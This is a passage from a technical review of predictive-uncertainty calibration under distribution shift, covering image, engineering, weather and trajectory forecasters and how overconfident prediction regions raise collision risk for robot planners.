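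For the real datasets, we can use the formula from earlier in this report to calculate from the lost coverage how far the predicted spread falls short of the true one. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on the prediction, a 90% interval that covers 80% of outcomes has a true spread 1.3 times the predicted one. At 60% coverage the factor is 2.0, and at 55% it is 2.2. Gustafsson and colleagues found very similar trends with nominal levels of 80% and 95%, but they did not test stricter levels such as 99.9%.

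#### When the spread shrinks on unfamiliar images

Ensembles came closest to 90% coverage on average over the real datasets, but not on the cell nuclei. There the Gaussian ensemble covered 55% of cases, while the simplest method, which uses the same interval width for every image, covered 84%. Gustafsson and colleagues write that they don't know why the methods with a variable width did so badly.

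Another of their results suggests an answer. They set a threshold on the Gaussian network's predicted variance that 5% of the validation images exceeded, but only about 0.1% of the images from the new hospital exceeded it. The network therefore predicted large spreads less often on the unfamiliar images, even though its intervals missed far more outcomes there. This would happen if the predicted log-variance sloped downwards away from the training data. A forecaster that adapts its spread to the input can therefore be less safe under shift than one with a constant width, which can't shrink in this way.

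#### Increasing the shift in steps

Gustafsson and colleagues also created three intermediate versions of the cell-counting test. The training range stayed at 50 to 150 cells, while the test range grew from 37.5–163.5 to 25–176, then 12.5–188.5 and finally 1–200. Coverage dropped at each step. It also dropped when they widened a gap in the chair angles.

Part of this decline occurs because, as the test range widens, the share of it outside the training range rises from 21% to 34%, 43% and 50%. Overall coverage would fall even if the intervals were equally bad for images just outside the training range and far outside it. The experiment shows that coverage depends on how much of the new data lies outside the training range, but not how quickly the intervals fail as a single input moves away from the training data.

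The size of a shift in real data is hard to judge in advance. Gustafsson and colleagues tried measuring it by the increase in average error from validation to test images. Larger increases generally went with worse coverage, though the cell nuclei were again an exception. However, an engineer can calculate this increase only after collecting true outcomes for the new data. They also tested the building networks on Vienna and on a county in Washington State, which might be expected to resemble the two American cities more than rural Austria does, but coverage showed no clear trend with apparent similarity.

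### Declining to answer

A forecaster could avoid the worst cases by giving no interval when an input looks unfamiliar, which is called selective prediction. The system computes an uncertainty score κ(x) and gives an interval only if the score is at most a threshold τ. Gustafsson and colleagues chose τ so that the network would give an interval for 95% of the validation images.

The score was either the network's own predicted variance or a measure of how common the image's features were in the training set. That measure came from a density model fitted to the training features or from the distance to the ten nearest training images. The table compares the density model with the predicted variance for the Gaussian network. Coverage counts only the images for which the network gave an answer.

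| Prediction task | Coverage without rejection | Density model: coverage | Density model: share answered | Predicted variance: coverage | Predicted variance: share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, tails | 54% | 89% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| Cell count, gap | 66% | 89% | 49% | 65% | 97% |
| Chair angle, gap | 69% | 91% | 65% | 69% | 98% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% | 75% | 69% |
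| Skin lesion size | 80% | 82% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% | 59% | 99.9% |
| Area of buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% | 73% | 71% |

On the synthetic images, the density model worked almost perfectly, rejecting about half of the images in both cell-counting tests and restoring coverage to 89%. The predicted variance hardly responded to gaps in the training data. When it was used to reject images, the network still made predictions for 97% or 98% of them, although about half of the cell counts and a third of the chair angles fell in those gaps.

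The density model failed differently on the real images. For heart volume, it rejected 29% of the images, yet coverage rose by only two points. From these figures, the intervals would have contained the truth for about 68% of the rejected images, compared with 75% of the accepted ones. In the cell-counting test with tails, the corresponding figures are 14% and 89%. The density model flagged many of the heart images as unusual, but this had little to do with whether their intervals were wide enough. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models, but leave the question open.

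Rejecting images on which an ensemble disagrees can lower coverage. The Gaussian ensemble's intervals for heart volume contained the true value for 80% of all images, but for only 76% of the images left after the rule rejected nearly a third. Disagreement widens the interval, so the rule discarded some of the widest intervals, which were the most likely to contain the true value. A planner would have done better to keep those intervals and give the object more room.

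### Later tests on engineering data

Newer benchmarks confirm that coverage falls, using quite different data and models. The most systematic, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), compares 12 methods on seven public datasets, using 95% intervals and three degrees of shift.

The first degree is an ordinary random split. In the second, a soft shift, the test data are concentrated towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature but still overlap the training data. A case with an average value has a 50% chance of entering the training set, while a case one standard deviation above the average has an 18% chance. In the third, a hard shift, the test conditions are almost or entirely absent from training. For example, the model predicts the strength of concrete older than 28 days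 from younger samples, or a power plant's output in its hottest hours from data on cooler ones. In two of the hard shifts, the relation between input and outcome changes while the inputs look much the same. In one, aircraft engines develop a new kind of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor operates in winter for the first time.

On the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The twelfth, a conformal method that may give no interval, stayed near 95% on the cases where it gave one, but it gave none for 85% of all cases. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few cases where it gave an interval.

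Lawal and colleagues traced the failures to different causes in different models. Methods based on decision trees give the same interval for every input beyond the last value a tree distinguishes, so the intervals don't widen where they should. Deep ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow. Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs and revert to a preset spread far from the data, could reach full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Shift can therefore also make a spread far too wide, which for a robot would mean a region so large that the arm never moves.

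The benchmark also weakens the case for preferring ensembles. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference in the methods' rankings under hard shift, although with only seven datasets, their statistical test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their networks were small and trained on at most 3,000 cases, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Improvements from tuning a method on held-out data from the training conditions predicted better results on the random split and under soft shift, but not under hard shift, where the correlation between the two improvements was 0.04. The choice of kernel, the function a Gaussian process uses to measure similarity, changed coverage under hard shift by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. An engineer who picks the hand forecaster with the best validation score therefore learns little about which one will keep the arm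 clear of a kneeling worker.

Coverage fell most where the prediction errors grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This is consistent with the mean forecast getting worse on unfamiliar inputs without the spread widening enough to match. It offers little support for the other possibility, that the mean remains right for each input and only the variation around it increases. Averages over a test set also hid some of the loss. Even under soft shift, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 points below the overall figure.

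*SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the tensile strength of steel with 90% conformal intervals, reports one more extreme result. When the test data came from a source absent from training, coverage fell to 37.6%, which is 52.4 points below the target. The system can also turn an interval into a probability that the steel exceeds a required minimum strength, much as a planner turns a spread into a collision probability. At 37.6% coverage, a stated probability of 95% would really be 69% if errors are Gaussian and centred on the prediction.

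### The weather task in Shifts

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark from industrial data that includes ten million weather records. The weather task is to predict air temperature from station measurements and the output of weather models. The training data cover tropical, dry and mild climates from September to early April, while the shifted test data cover snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July.

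Malinin and colleagues' main forecaster is an ensemble of ten tree-based models, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. Its root-mean-square error rose from 1.52 °C on familiar data to 2.37 °C on shifted data. If the predicted spread had been right on familiar data and stayed the same on shifted data, a 95% interval would have covered about 79% of the shifted cases. The actual coverage is unknown because they evaluated the temperature forecasts with retention curves, which show how the total error falls as true values replace the forecasts, starting with the least certain. The predicted spreads only determine the order of replacement, so halving them all would not change the curve.

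A randomly chosen forecast on shifted data had a larger total variance than a randomly chosen one on familiar data 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Disagreement between the ten models was larger on the shifted forecast 78% to 80% of the time, depending on the measure of disagreement. The shift therefore showed up in the models' disagreement, but only weakly in the total spread, which sets the width of an interval.

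Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, examined the size of the spreads in the same kind of forecaster. They sorted the forecasts by predicted variance, divided them into N bins and computed

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}(b)-\text{RMSE}(b)|}{\text{RMV}(b)},$$

where RMV is the root of the mean predicted variance in a bin and RMSE is the actual root-mean-square error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. The ensemble scored 1.08 and a single model 3.55.

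The scores also imply a minimum level of overconfidence, which Lakara and colleagues don't mention. A bin whose predicted spreads are too large contributes at most 1 to the average, because its error can't be less than zero. The ensemble's average of 1.08 is therefore possible only if the error in at least one bin was at least 2.08 times the predicted spread. For the single model, the factor is at least 4.55. Some of the forecasts were thus severely overconfident, and the ensemble reduced this overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. But a few extreme bins could account for most of either score, and one score per model doesn't show how much of the miscalibration arose on shifted data.

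### Pretrained forecasters that stay calibrated

The best evidence that forecasting models are not always overconfident comes from large time-series models. Developers train these on many kinds of series, such as sales, energy use and traffic, so that the models can forecast a new series without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on six datasets, including blood glucose, heart rate and crime reports. As far as they know, none of the models had trained on these data, except for two that had seen one of the datasets.

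They measured calibration by comparing the nine predicted quantiles from 10% to 90% with the outcomes:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q}\left|\,q-\text{share of outcomes at or below the predicted } q\text{-quantile}\,\right|.$$

On five of the six datasets, the pretrained models scored around 0.05 or less, and on several they stayed there even when forecasting 64 steps ahead. They tended not to be systematically overconfident or underconfident. Two conventional forecasters, the statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, were generally worse calibrated, although they had trained on earlier data from the same series. On the sixth dataset, monthly patent counts, every model was poorly calibrated.

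Adler and colleagues chose this measure because the usual scores for probabilistic forecasts mix calibration with accuracy. On the glucose data, ARIMA would have ranked as the best-calibrated model under one common score, but it did not rank first under the direct measure.

The result from Adler and colleagues limits the 2023 finding, because it shows that a network can keep a reasonable spread on a dataset it has never seen. It does not overturn that finding, because a new series may still resemble many in a very broad training set, and Adler and colleagues did not measure how far the new data differed from the training data or increase that difference step by step. Broad training may work mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, which would leave the spread as unreliable as before on inputs that are still unfamiliar. The hand forecaster described at the beginning of this report is a small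 network trained on far less varied data, so in this respect it is closer to the image networks of Gustafsson and colleagues.

The quantiles in this test are also a poor guide to calibration at the levels that matter for safety. If a forecaster's errors are Gaussian and its spread is consistently too small by a factor of 1.4, its PCE would be only about 0.05, which Adler and colleagues would count as good calibration. But its 95% intervals would cover only 84% of outcomes, and its 99.9% intervals would miss about 19 times as often as they should. These models show no systematic overconfidence, so such a consistent error is unlikely for them overall. It could still occur on individual series, which matters because a robot depends on the spread for the movement in front of it.

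## What has been measured in forecasts of moving people and vehicles?

Researchers who forecast the motion of people and vehicles often test their models in unfamiliar places, but they rarely measure coverage, which is how often the true position falls inside the predicted region. In most of these tests, they report the error of the mean forecast or how well the predicted uncertainty ranks those errors. There is therefore less evidence on coverage under shift for these forecasts than for images and engineering data.

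### Pedestrians in a new scene

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues ran the most direct test, using four recorded pedestrian scenes (ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV). Their newest baseline, the network DSTIGCN, takes 3.2 seconds of movement and outputs a Gaussian forecast for each of 12 steps over the next 4.8 seconds. They first trained and tested it within each scene, using 70% of the data for training. Then they trained it on three scenes and tested it on the fourth.

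To measure calibration, they compared the coverage ĉ of the regions with the nominal level c at 100 levels and averaged the absolute differences:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left|\hat c_j - c_j\right|.$$

The table shows the results for DSTIGCN with its usual loss, the NLL. The last column gives the coverage of the three-standard-deviation region, which should be 99%.

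| Test scene | ADE, trained on same scene | ADE, trained on other scenes | Calibration error, same scene | Calibration error, other scenes | Coverage of 99% region, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.14 m | 0.93 m | 0.157 | 0.274 | 62% |
| HOTEL | 0.23 m | 0.56 m | 0.073 | 0.150 | 85% |
| ZARA | 0.32 m | 0.36 m | 0.089 | 0.103 | 81% |
| UNIV | 0.53 m | 0.62 m | 0.111 | 0.255 | 79% |
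| Average | 0.56 m | 0.62 m | 0.109 | 0.196 | 77% |

On ETH, the network trained on the other scenes had a more accurate mean forecast than the one trained on ETH itself, but much worse calibration. Someone choosing between the two by average error would have picked the worse-calibrated one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shift, because the network trained on the other scenes also had more training data. ETH is a small dataset, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the large error of the network trained on it to overfitting. On the other three scenes, training on different scenes made both the mean forecast and the calibration worse. Over all four scenes, the average error rose by 11% and the calibration error by 80%.

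The calibration error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the regions were too small or too large. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and centred on the forecast, with a true spread r times the predicted one. Averaging the two-dimensional coverage formula over all levels then gives

$$\text{calibration error} = \left|\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}-\frac12\right|.$$

The value of 0.274 on ETH is equally consistent with a predicted spread that is too small or too large by a factor of 1.85. A 95% region would cover 58% of outcomes if the spread is too small, and practically all of them if it is too large.

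The paper's appendix shows whether forecasts were overconfident or underconfident, but only for networks trained and tested on the same scene. Even then, DSTIGCN was overconfident at two and three standard deviations in every scene. On ETH, the regions within one, two and three standard deviations should have contained 39%, 86% and 99% of positions, but contained 32%, 50% and 62%. Correcting them would require multiplying the predicted standard deviation by 1.1, 1.7 and 2.1 respectively, so no single factor would correct all three. The errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the regions fall furthest short at the high coverage levels that matter for a safety margin.

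The higher calibration errors in new scenes are most likely due to greater overconfidence, since the network was already overconfident and its errors mostly grew. This isn't certain, because pedestrians in HOTEL were the easiest to forecast, and a network trained on less predictable scenes might give them too large a spread.

Averaging over 100 levels also gives little weight to the few that a planner would use. Another network, Social-LSTM, had a calibration error of 0.177 when trained and tested on ZARA, worse than DSTIGCN's 0.157 on ETH. Yet a planner would be much safer with Social-LSTM, because its 99% region contained about 95% of positions, while DSTIGCN's contained 62%. Most of Social-LSTM's error came from low levels, where its regions were too large. The region that should have contained 39% of positions contained 67%.

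#### A loss that targets calibration

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also trained DSTIGCN with their own loss. The loss compares the squared Mahalanobis distances of the training outcomes with the chi-squared distribution they should follow, and separately penalizes errors in the mean. Within scenes, training with this loss reduced the average calibration error from 0.109 to 0.056 and raised the coverage of the 99% region from 77% to 96%.

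In new scenes, the new loss had an average calibration error of 0.152, compared with 0.196 for the NLL. But moving to a new scene raised its error by 0.096, slightly more than the 0.087 increase for the NLL. On UNIV its error rose from 0.026 to 0.191, and on ZARA it did worse than the NLL. One would expect this, because the new loss corrects the spread using training outcomes, which contain no information about how errors will grow elsewhere.

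### Vehicles in other cities

The Shifts benchmark, whose weather task appeared in the previous section, also has a motion task with 600,000 scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars. Malinin and colleagues give the model five seconds of traffic and a map, and it predicts a vehicle's path for the next five seconds. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted scenes in the final test come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include precipitation.

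All the baseline models became less accurate on the shifted scenes. For an ensemble of five behavioural-cloning networks, which learn to imitate recorded driving, the average displacement error rose from 1.03 to 1.30 m, or 26%, and the error at the end of the path rose by 32%. (Each forecast consists of up to five candidate paths, and these errors weight the paths by the model's confidence in them.)

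The predicted uncertainty barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. For this ensemble, a random shifted scene had a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one 52% of the time. The other baselines with published figures in the final test ranged from 51% to 53%. Chance would give 50%, and the weather ensemble reached 66%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what drivers will do is high in all scenes and hides the effect of the shift.

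The benchmark does not score coverage, but the two results together suggest that coverage falls short in the new cities. If the predicted spreads had been right in Moscow and stayed the same while typical errors grew by 26%, a 95% region in two dimensions would cover about 85% of positions in the new cities. This estimate is rough because the uncertainty score combines several paths and is not itself a spread.

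#### Ranking errors without sizing regions

As in the weather task, the main scores come from retention curves, which depend only on the order of the uncertainties. Suppose a model predicts spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m for three kinds of manoeuvre, and the true spreads are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m. The ranking is perfect, but every prediction region is only a quarter of the correct width. In two dimensions, the 95% regions would contain the vehicle 17% of the time.

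Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, built a training loss around this idea of ranking. It sorts forecasts into four groups according to whether their error is low (L) or high (H) and whether the model is certain (C) or uncertain (U). The quantity to maximise is the share of forecasts in the two desirable groups:

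$$\text{EaU} = \frac{n_{LC}+n_{HU}}{n_{LC}+n_{LU}+n_{HC}+n_{HU}}.$$

The training procedure replaces the counts with smooth approximations and adds −log EaU to the usual NLL. For a single behavioural-cloning network on the Shifts motion task, this raised the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.48 to 0.56 on familiar scenes and from 0.53 to 0.62 on shifted ones. Even at the highest correlation, the uncertainty score accounts for only 39% of the variation in error.

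Kose and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its uncertainty follows its error in this way, which is a weaker requirement than coverage. A planner could use such an uncertainty score to decide when to slow down or hand over to a human operator, but it would also need a way to convert the score into metres of clearance. A conversion learned from familiar scenes may give the wrong clearance in new ones, even if higher scores still go with larger errors.

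The results also show that the combined scores can be misleading. Without the new loss, the network's error was slightly higher on shifted scenes (1.52 m) than on familiar ones (1.48 m). Yet the area under its retention curve, where lower is better, was 0.36 on shifted scenes and 0.42 on familiar ones. This score was better under shift because the network's uncertainties ranked the errors better there.

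A first version of the new loss improved the area over all scenes from 0.42 to 0.36 but raised the average error from 1.48 to 1.88 m. Kose and colleagues fixed this by giving triple weight to forecasts that were both accurate and certain. The final version reduced the error of the second type of network they tested by 5% on familiar scenes but by less than 1% on shifted ones.

#### Traffic rules as prior knowledge

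*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method meant to make forecasts transfer between cities by teaching the network traffic rules. The network assigns probabilities to 415 preset paths for a vehicle over the next six seconds. A language model translates written rules, such as staying on the road and stopping at red lights, into short programs, which people then check. The programs mark the preset paths that obey the rules in each training scene. The network first learns to predict these marks, and the resulting distribution over its output weights then serves as the prior for training on real driving.

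The network's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. For path c, its uncertainty about the weights follows from

$$\Sigma_c^{-1} \approx I + \sum_i p_{i,c}(1-p_{i,c})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,$$

where Φᵢ contains the features of training scene i and p is the predicted probability of the path. Like the matrix Λ in SPARC, this leaves directions without training data uncertain. When the rules supply the prior, a scaled version of the matrix from the first stage replaces I. The first stage uses the same scenes as the second, so it adds no evidence in directions that are missing from them. The earlier layers use spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input and can help to prevent feature collapse.

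Manas and colleagues trained SHIFT on nuScenes data from either Boston or Singapore and tested it on data from the other city. Boston has a more grid-like layout and right-hand traffic, while Singapore has curved intersections and left-hand traffic. The rank in the table is the position of the path closest to the true one when all 415 paths are ordered by predicted probability.

| Tested in | Trained in | Final error of the most probable path | NLL | Rank of the true path |
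|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 9.61 m | 3.19 | 12.2 |
| Boston | Singapore | 11.21 m | 3.54 | 17.6 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 9.45 m | 3.23 | 12.5 |
| Singapore | Boston | 10.09 m | 3.47 | 16.6 |

SHIFT was more accurate than two related networks in every combination of cities, but most of its advantage was also present without a shift. When SHIFT was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.35 higher than that of a network trained in Boston. For a simpler Gaussian-process network without rules, the difference was 0.34. From Boston to Singapore, SHIFT's final NLL was no better than that of the simpler network with rules.

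An NLL of 3.19 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.1% for the true path, and 3.54 to one of 2.9%. The decline could mean that SHIFT became overconfident in the wrong paths, or that it spread its probability more evenly, as a forecaster should in an unfamiliar city. The rank can't distinguish these cases either, because making every forecast more extreme doesn't change the order of the paths. Manas and colleagues measure calibration error when training and test data include both cities (0.02 for SHIFT and 0.05 for the original network), but not in their comparison across cities.

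The Singapore-to-Boston test by Itkina and Kochenderfer, described earlier, remains the better source on calibration between these two cities.

Using traffic rules in a forecast may also make the safety margin too small. A forecaster with a rule that vehicles stop at red lights will be right more often, but it will assign less probability to a driver who doesn't stop. Manas and colleagues treat the rules as preferences that driving data can override, which helps if the training data contain enough violations.

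Work before 2025 also concentrated on errors. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) cites a study in which 60% of existing scenes could be modified to make trajectory predictors fail. It also cites a study that compared baseline models on four datasets and used heat maps to measure uncertainty.

### Hands beside a robot

The best coverage results in this field come from the hand forecaster introduced at the start. One second ahead, its coverage was close to nominal at 90% and 95% and somewhat below nominal at 99%. If the errors were Gaussian, their true spread would have to be slightly smaller than predicted to match the 90% result, but about 1.1 times as large as predicted to match the 99% result. The errors therefore have heavier tails than the network assumes, though the effect is much milder than it was for pedestrians.

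Some of the heavy tail may come from sensor errors. The recordings of Busellato and colleagues include a top speed of 7.4 m/s and an acceleration of 256 m/s², 26 times that of gravity. At 30 measurements a second, a single reading that misplaced the hand by about 25 cm would produce values this large. A forecaster can't be expected to predict such jumps, but a robot that receives them as measurements still has to react safely.

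In the recordings used for training and for the coverage test, the hand moved at 0.17 m/s on average. In the first of two more demanding robot trials, a second robot repeatedly moved a wooden hand upwards at a peak speed of 1 m/s to imitate a sudden movement. In the second, a person made the same movement while the robot handed over an object. These trials measured distances, speeds and breaches of the safety distance, but not coverage. The network's intervals may have been reliable at these speeds too, but the good coverage figures from the recordings are not evidence of that.

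The human trial also had only three runs with one operator, who followed instructions. Busellato and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. The trial can't show how coverage varies between people, or what happens when someone does something they weren't instructed to do.

### Captured and estimated poses

Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, point out that researchers train and test whole-body motion predictors on histories from motion capture, while a deployed robot has to estimate poses from its cameras. They write that nobody has tested how these predictors behave under the shift to estimated input.

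That claim is too strong. Bermuth and colleagues found larger forecast errors with estimated poses. Thumm and colleagues' system, which Zhang and Cui themselves cite, forecasts from camera images and passes the uncertainty of the estimated pose to the predictor. But none of these works compares the coverage of the same forecaster's regions on captured and estimated poses.

Zhang and Cui want to combine two existing networks. KNOWN estimates the body's pose from an image, with an average joint error of 56 mm on Human3.6M and 70 mm on the images it marks as unlike most of its training data. PhysMoP forecasts motion from captured poses, with an error of 2.1 mm at 80 milliseconds. The two errors use different alignments of the body, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the uncertainty about where the joints are now may be many times larger than the published forecasting error.

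PhysMoP may be especially sensitive to this because part of it works with accelerations. To estimate an acceleration from three successive positions, one computes

$$a \approx \frac{x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation s, the acceleration has an error of √6 s/Δt², where Δt is the time between images. At 30 images a second, position errors of 1 cm produce an acceleration error of 22 m/s², whereas the hands in Busellato and colleagues' recordings accelerated at 1.4 m/s² on average. The real error should be lower, because errors in successive images are usually similar and partly cancel out. PhysMoP also combines its physical model with a second forecast learned directly from data, which limits the effect of these errors.

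PhysMoP has been tested on one new dataset, again with captured poses. After training on a large collection called AMASS, it forecast motion in 3DPW, a set of outdoor and everyday recordings. Its error at 80 milliseconds was 0.7 mm, compared with 12.1 mm for an earlier predictor. At one second, the horizon that the hand-tracking robot uses, the errors were 71 and 72 mm, so the advantage had almost disappeared. PhysMoP predicts no spread, so the test does not measure coverage.

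Zhang and Cui propose, but have not yet run, an experiment on 3DPW that would begin to close the gap. PhysMoP would forecast up to 0.4 seconds ahead from the true pose history, from KNOWN's best estimate of it, and from several versions that account for the estimate's uncertainty. One version draws many possible histories from KNOWN's predicted distribution and makes a forecast from each. The spread of those forecasts would give a 90% interval, and the experiment would measure its coverage.

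The interval obtained by sampling histories would probably be too small at longer horizons, because it accounts for uncertainty about the present pose but not for the variety of possible futures or for what PhysMoP failed to learn. PhysMoP makes a single forecast from each history, so if the pose were known exactly, all the forecasts would agree and the interval would have no width, even though a worker could still reach for either of two bins.

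The hand forecaster mostly avoids the problem because Busellato and colleagues trained it on measurements from the same type of sensor that the robot uses, so its intervals already include the sensor's usual errors. If poor lighting, a glove or a different sensor changed those errors, the intervals would not account for the change.

### Whole tubes on new movements

None of the works discussed here measures how often a complete tube contains the movement when the action, the person or the dataset is new. Hossain and colleagues calibrated and tested SPARC's tubes on windows from the same pool. Thumm and colleagues counted forecasts with at least one miss, but on familiar kinds of data. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues changed the scene, but they examined separate regions rather than complete tubes, and they reported calibration error without a sign, so their results don't show whether the regions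 were too small or too large.

A tube can't contain more paths than its worst region does, so when DSTIGCN was trained and tested on ETH, a tube made of its twelve 99% regions could have contained at most 62% of the paths. For the hand forecaster, an average of 2.4% of points fell outside the 99% intervals over the 30 steps of a one-second forecast. The share of tubes that failed would have been between 2.4%, if the same forecasts missed at every step, and 72%, if no forecast missed more than once. The published figures for new scenes don't show whether the regions were too small or too large, so they can't be used to calculate even limits this wide.

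## What does an overconfident prediction region do to a robot's plan?

Coverage counts every forecast equally, but a planner relies on some forecasts more than others. It compares possible paths and usually takes the best-scoring one that satisfies its safety limit, so it tends to pass close to people whose predicted spread is small. Some of these people are easy to predict, but for others the forecaster has underestimated the spread, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases.

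Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each of which passes one pedestrian. The true spread of the forecast error is 0.4 m for both pedestrians, but the forecaster predicts 0.4 m for the first and 0.2 m for the second. If the planner allows a 2.5% chance of contact, its safety margin is 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.78 m on the first route and 0.39 m on the second. With the routes otherwise equal, it takes the second because that one needs a smaller detour. The actual chance of contact there is

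$$1-\Phi(0.39/0.4) = 16\%,$$

more than six times the limit.

A wider choice of routes makes this worse. Suppose each of ten such routes has a 10% chance that its predicted spread is half the true one. A route picked at random has an average 3.9% chance of contact. But the planner picks an overconfident route whenever there is one, which happens 65% of the time, so the average for its chosen routes is 11.5%. With 30 routes, it is 15.8%. Routes whose predicted spreads are too large would not offset this, because the planner avoids them.

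An overconfident prediction region does harm only if the planner uses the extra space that the region appears to leave free. In a wide corridor where the robot stays 1 m clear of the pedestrian anyway, the chance of contact is 0.6% whatever spread the forecaster predicts.

### Model exploitation

Model exploitation is a closely related failure in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a model of how the world responds to actions. The program then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that the model predicts will earn the most reward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies the offline case, where the program has only a fixed set of recordings and can't correct its model by trying things out. The model is less accurate for situations and actions unlike those in the recordings, and the search may settle on a policy because the model overestimates its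 reward.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward r for taking action a in state s:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u is an estimate of the model's error. The argument for it starts from the gap between the total reward in the model and in reality. That gap is a discounted sum, over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, of how much each wrong prediction changes the expected future reward. Each change is at most the error in the predicted next state multiplied by a constant c, which reflects how large future rewards can be. If u is never below the true error and λ = γc, where γ is the discount factor, the penalised total is a lower bound on what the policy would earn in reality. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, c is 100, so a 1% error costs about one step's full reward.

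The bound holds only if u is an upper limit on the error, but Yu and colleagues estimate u with heuristics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the heuristic MOPO uses in practice, which is the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts. If every member predicts too little spread on an unfamiliar input, the penalty there is too small.

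Zhang and Cui apply the same warning to forecasts of people, arguing that a planner, as an optimiser, will exploit any error the model doesn't flag. But most models that forecast human motion, including the one they propose, don't take the robot's actions as input. A planner can choose among these models' forecasts, as in the two-route example, but it can't give the models unfamiliar inputs by considering unusual actions.

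When a model does respond to actions, optimising a plan can lead it into states that were rare or absent in training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this problem, in which the model's errors are large and accumulate from step to step. The paper proposes correcting the trajectories that the planner produces and training the model on them. For the arm at the bench, a comparable step would be to record workers while the planner is in control. The recordings would also show whether workers pull back from the arm.

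It is less clear how often exploitation does real damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which the model rates one policy above another that is actually better. The two-route example fits this definition if a contact is worse than the detour. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. But a reversal can be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a harmful one. For a relaxed definition that ignores small reversals, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out the larger ones.

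Measurements are mixed on whether planners exploit errors in their models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites a case in which the true return fell as the planner refined its plan, while the predicted return stayed high. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for several planners. At the shortest horizon, every planner overestimated its return by about 2, which the paper attributes to how the model learned to value future states. The paper found no evidence that its main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than a planner that samples plans at random.

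### Penalising uncertainty in the wrong place

A penalty like MOPO's can fail to make a robot safer. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner sampled 50 action sequences and chose the one with the lowest sum of distance to the goal and a weighted risk term. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

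| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance measured by laser scanner (lidar) | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Wang explains that ensembles disagree where movement is hard to predict, whereas collisions happen near obstacles. The correlation between the two was only 0.11. Penalising disagreement therefore steers the robot towards predictable places, which may be close to an obstacle in a narrow passage.

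The increase from 26% to 34%, or from 52 collisions to 68, is not conclusive. If the episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang also describes disagreement as anti-correlated with safety, but the measured correlation is weak and in the right direction, with slightly more disagreement where collisions occurred. If the extra collisions are real, they must come from where the planner went in response to the penalty. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and where crossing a boundary has abrupt consequences.

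A prediction region uses uncertainty differently from a penalty on uncertainty. When the predicted spread around a pedestrian is large, the robot keeps farther from that pedestrian, but it doesn't avoid unpredictable places in general. Wang's result is therefore a reason to be careful with uncertainty penalties, but it isn't evidence against safety margins based on a spread of the right size.

### Does better calibration lead to fewer collisions?

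Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested this by connecting pedestrian forecasters to a planner. They trained each of four networks twice, once with the usual NLL and once with their calibration loss. Training and test data came from the same scene, unlike in their leave-one-scene-out test.

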